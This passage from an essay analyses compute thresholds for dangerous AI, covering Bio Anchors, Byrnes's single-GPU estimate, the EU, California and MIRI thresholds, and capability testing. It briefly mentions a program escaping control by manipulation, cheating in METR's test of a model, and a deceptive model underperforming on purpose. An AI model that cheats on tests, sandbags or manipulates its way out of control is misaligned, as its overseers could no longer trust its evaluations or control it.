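*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that this forecast's main error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing needed for the same result. Cotra had relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, about 30 percent a year, and said this was the part of the report she had researched least. Epoch later estimated a threefold improvement per year for leading AI models. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45, which doesn't fit the arithmetic above.

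Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective compute grow by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the expected 3.6. Over five years, that compounds to a factor of 140,000 instead of 600. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into an updated version of the model, its forecast for human-level AI moved to 2030. The new forecast doesn't test whether any of the anchors is right.

The retrospective also argues that the short-horizon anchor is ruled out because AI systems can now do tasks that take people hours, but this doesn't follow. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, whereas METR's time horizon is the length of the tasks a trained model can complete. Language models learn much of what they know by predicting the next word, where feedback is immediate. If that training lets them do tasks that take people hours, it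 is some evidence for the short-horizon anchor.

### A trillion times more computing

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked what people could build with the algorithms of 2020 if computers suddenly became 10^12 times faster, rather than how much computing a powerful AI needs. With that speedup, a project that used 10^23 FLOP in reality could use 10^35.

One of his ideas was to train a game-playing network the size of a human brain on all 30,000 games in a large online shop, using about 10^34 FLOP. Another was a language model with 10^17 weights, almost a million times as many as GPT-3. He also suggested scanning a brain, simulating it crudely and improving the simulation by evolution. He thought it very likely that at least one such project would transform the world.

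A critic applied the last idea to a worm with 302 neurons. Evolving 100 simulated worms for 100 generations, with one simulated day each, would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP and cost around three dollars. The critic knew of nobody who had produced anything as capable as a worm this way, and asked why a human brain should be easier. Kokotajlo answered that worms are harder to simulate per neuron, but agreed that the difference was probably not enormous.

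The amount of computing in the scenario might be enough, but smaller amounts can also be dangerous. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in July 2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is 200 million times less than 10^35, but models trained with roughly this much computing already help people find and exploit flaws in software. Effective computing is also approaching the amount in the scenario faster than it would through hardware alone. If it grows by a factor of 10.7 a year, it will increase by twelve orders of magnitude in less than 12 years, compared with almost 22 years at the rate Cotra expected.

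### From a Commodore 64 to a supercomputer

Engineers can calculate how much uranium is safe to keep in one place. *Thoughts on Hardware limits to Prevent AGI?*, a LessWrong post, asks whether a similar calculation is possible for computers. In its thought experiment, astronomers find a damaged alien probe containing programs that nobody understands, and people must decide how powerful a computer they can safely let those programs use. The owner of the magic laptop faces the same decision about the program that wins a search.

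| Computer | Speed (operations per second) | Memory | The post's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 25 thousand | 64 KB | Almost certainly safe on its own |
| Cray-1 | 160 million | 8 MB | Probably safe |
| Raspberry Pi 4B | 13.5 billion | 4 GB | Unknown |
| IBM Watson (2011) | 80 trillion | 16 TB | Probably dangerous |
| One of the ten fastest computers in 2023 | 60 quadrillion | 1,000 TB | Almost certainly dangerous |

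The argument for the Commodore 64 depends on memory. A program that escapes human control would need fluent language or a simulation of its surroundings good enough to manipulate them. An ordinary vocabulary of 20,000 words doesn't fit in 64 KB without compression. Neither does a simulation of a cube with ten points along each side, since storing nine 4-byte numbers per point at the beginning and end takes 72,000 bytes. The argument for the supercomputer relies on an estimate that 20 quadrillion operations per second would be enough to emulate a human brain. The two machines differ by a factor of 2.4 trillion, and the post has no firm way to narrow that gap.

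The post makes a mistake in part of its case against Watson. Google trained its language model LaMDA on 1,024 chips, but the post assumes a single machine that did 123 trillion operations per second for 57.7 days, and so concludes that Watson could have done the same within a year. Each chip had a top speed of that order, and the training took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which would have taken Watson about 140 years. Still, a machine can become more dangerous without any change to its hardware, because algorithms improve. After five years of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year, the same training would take Watson only about seven months.

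Limits on individual machines also fail if people can connect the machines. About 6,000 Raspberry Pis together are as fast as one Watson. The post suggests setting any legal limit at least a thousand times below the level considered dangerous.

### The case that one gaming computer is enough

Steven Byrnes puts the compute threshold for danger much lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gives a 75 percent chance that one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that programmers have already found the right algorithm and spent years improving it.

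Between 10^13 and 10^14 signals pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, every second. Byrnes allows one operation for each signal, which gives at most 10^14 operations per second, roughly the speed of the graphics card. He started from Joe Carlsmith's more cautious estimate, which allows up to 10^15 signals per second and 100 operations for each, or 10^17 operations per second.

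Byrnes thinks even 10^14 is generous, because running the brain's algorithm directly should take far less computation than imitating its neurons. He compares this with the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 megahertz. A program that imitates the console exactly needs a PC about a thousand times faster, but PCs running at 25 megahertz could imitate it well enough to play the games. Byrnes also estimates that a brain stores at most 100 billion bits of learned information, or 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit in the card's 24 gigabytes of memory.

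In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes extends the claim to training. He expects a new kind of AI modelled on the brain's learning algorithm to need a thousandth of the training compute of 2022's language models. Google's PaLM, a large model from that year, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the new AI would need about 2.5 × 10^21. One RTX 4090 graphics card at full speed could do that in just over a year. Tens of thousands of people and organisations could then train a superhuman AI, and Byrnes thinks that monitoring data centres would help only slightly. The decisive research would be small experiments that anyone can publish, and he thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate those.

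One objection is that large companies would have much more powerful AI systems and could use them to protect everyone else. Byrnes answers that capable institutions already fail to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, so it isn't safe to assume they would use better AI well. Another objection is that operations per second are the wrong measure, because a brain constantly moves information between distant neurons, and moving data is often what limits a graphics card's speed.

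Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become fully general AI, however large they get. The models of 2026 can do much more than those of 2023, which makes his prediction less certain. But they don't test his hardware estimate, because it concerns an algorithm that nobody has found. If the estimate is right, every compute threshold in law is far too high.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

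The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Its developer has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act uses training compute as an approximate measure of capability, and 10^25 FLOP was close to what the largest models used when legislators negotiated the Act in 2023. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category.

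California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about them and report critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The higher threshold and the revenue test keep most of the burden on a few large companies.

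MIRI's proposed international treaty is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban starts well below the compute used to train the leading models because nobody knows where the danger begins. The treaty would also restrict research into better algorithms and require the registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so a secret cluster too small to require registration could do little harm with known methods.

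| FLOP | What it corresponds to |
|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^21 | Byrnes's estimate for training a brain-like AI, compared with PaLM |
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins under MIRI's proposal |
| 10^24 | MIRI's proposed ban |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM (2022) |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act |
| 3.4 × 10^25 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) |
| 10^26 | SB 53 |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | Claude Opus 4 (2025) |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 (2025) |
| 10^28 to 10^41 | Medians of Cotra's anchors |

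The figures for recent models are outside estimates. Epoch AI calls its number for Claude Opus 4 speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so an outsider can't tell whether that model is above California's threshold. The developer can, because it knows which chips it used and for how long. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can work out before training whether the rule will apply, without anyone having to agree on a definition of intelligence first.

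Both laws also limit the threshold to models with general abilities. Without that condition, playing every tic-tac-toe strategy against every other would be regulated simply because it takes so much computing. The legal answer to the 2020 question therefore already depends on both the amount of computing and the kind of task.

### How quickly a threshold becomes outdated

Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train. If algorithmic progress divides the compute required by r each year, then after t years the capability requires 10^26 / r^t FLOP. The table below uses Epoch's factor of 3 and a much larger one of 16. Estimates of algorithmic progress can differ by a factor of ten depending on the task, so neither rate will hold for every capability.

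| Years later | At 3 times a year | At 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^21 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^19 |

At the slower rate, the compute needed for the capability drops below the EU's threshold after about two years and one month, and below the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban after a little over four years. At the faster rate, this takes 10 and 20 months, respectively. After five years at the slower rate, a single RTX 4090 at full speed would need about 180 years to train the model, compared with 15 days at the faster rate. This calculation ignores the card's limited memory. The faster rate also probably can't last for five years, because every task requires some minimum amount of compute.

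*Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading models on several benchmarks. Anyone can download these models instead of training their own. However, benchmarks mostly consist of short questions, and the delay may be longer for difficult work such as breaking into a well-protected network.

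Legislators can change a threshold, but whether they should raise or lower it depends on its purpose. Epoch estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threshold of 10^26 meant to cover only the leading models would have to rise to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years. A threshold meant to cover every model with a particular dangerous capability would have to fall from 10^26 to about 10^25 over the same period, even at the slower rate of algorithmic progress.

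A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating the trend, Epoch expected around 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Lowering the threshold would add many more. MIRI's proposal avoids the need to keep lowering it only because it also aims to stop algorithmic progress.

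### Computing that the thresholds miss

A model's abilities also depend on how much computing people use to run it. Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and an agent may work on one task for hours. A model with 100 billion active weights does roughly 2 × 10^11 operations for each word or part of a word it writes. A million copies that each write 10 million words would use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, none of which counts towards the model's training compute. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the best, which is itself a small program search, also uses computing that doesn't count as training.

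OpenAI's models show that a newer system can need less training. Earlier GPT releases were each about 100 times larger than the one before. On that trend, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its initial training on text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025). But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that it used less compute than its predecessor. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to reason and follow instructions.

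Both laws count post-training, so this change isn't a loophole in itself. But it does mean that a model trained with less compute may be more capable than one trained with more. Epoch's comparison covers only the final training run. If it included experiments, GPT-5 would probably have taken more compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch also expected training runs to grow again, with GPT-6, the next flagship model, using more compute than GPT-4.5.

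By late 2026, the cost of crossing a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP was small for a leading company. Epoch AI estimated the computing used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet from reports that the training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which suggests that 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, about 100 times as much. The company's spending was growing fourfold a year.

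### Testing what a model can do

The alternative to a compute threshold is to test the capability itself. OpenAI's rules, in the version published in April 2025, define two levels of danger, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities.

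No compute threshold in force could have made this distinction. Grok-3 was above 10^26 FLOP a year and a half earlier, and Astra very probably is too, so California's threshold puts them in the same category. A capability threshold also doesn't become outdated when algorithms improve. It would still apply to a model that could do what Astra does but was trained with 10^23 FLOP.

Tests have other weaknesses. Cheating can make a result hard to interpret, as it did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. A poor result can also mean that the testers gave the model the wrong tools or too little time, and a deceptive model might do badly on purpose. In this case OpenAI classified its own product by its own definition and had a commercial interest in the outcome. A classification of one version also doesn't establish the level of the next, and Epoch published tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November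 2026.

Tests also come late, because they need a trained model, which may already have caused harm by then. A compute threshold can apply before training starts, so it works better for deciding who has to test, and how early, than for deciding which models are dangerous. But it would still miss the small training runs that Byrnes worries about.

Developers who use gradient descent can also test a model at intervals while it improves, and stop if a result alarms them. Exhaustive search offers no such warning, because its best program so far may be a lookup table and the next one that beats it may be a planner unrelated to the table. So the laptop's owner would have to set the time cap and restrict the output before the search began.
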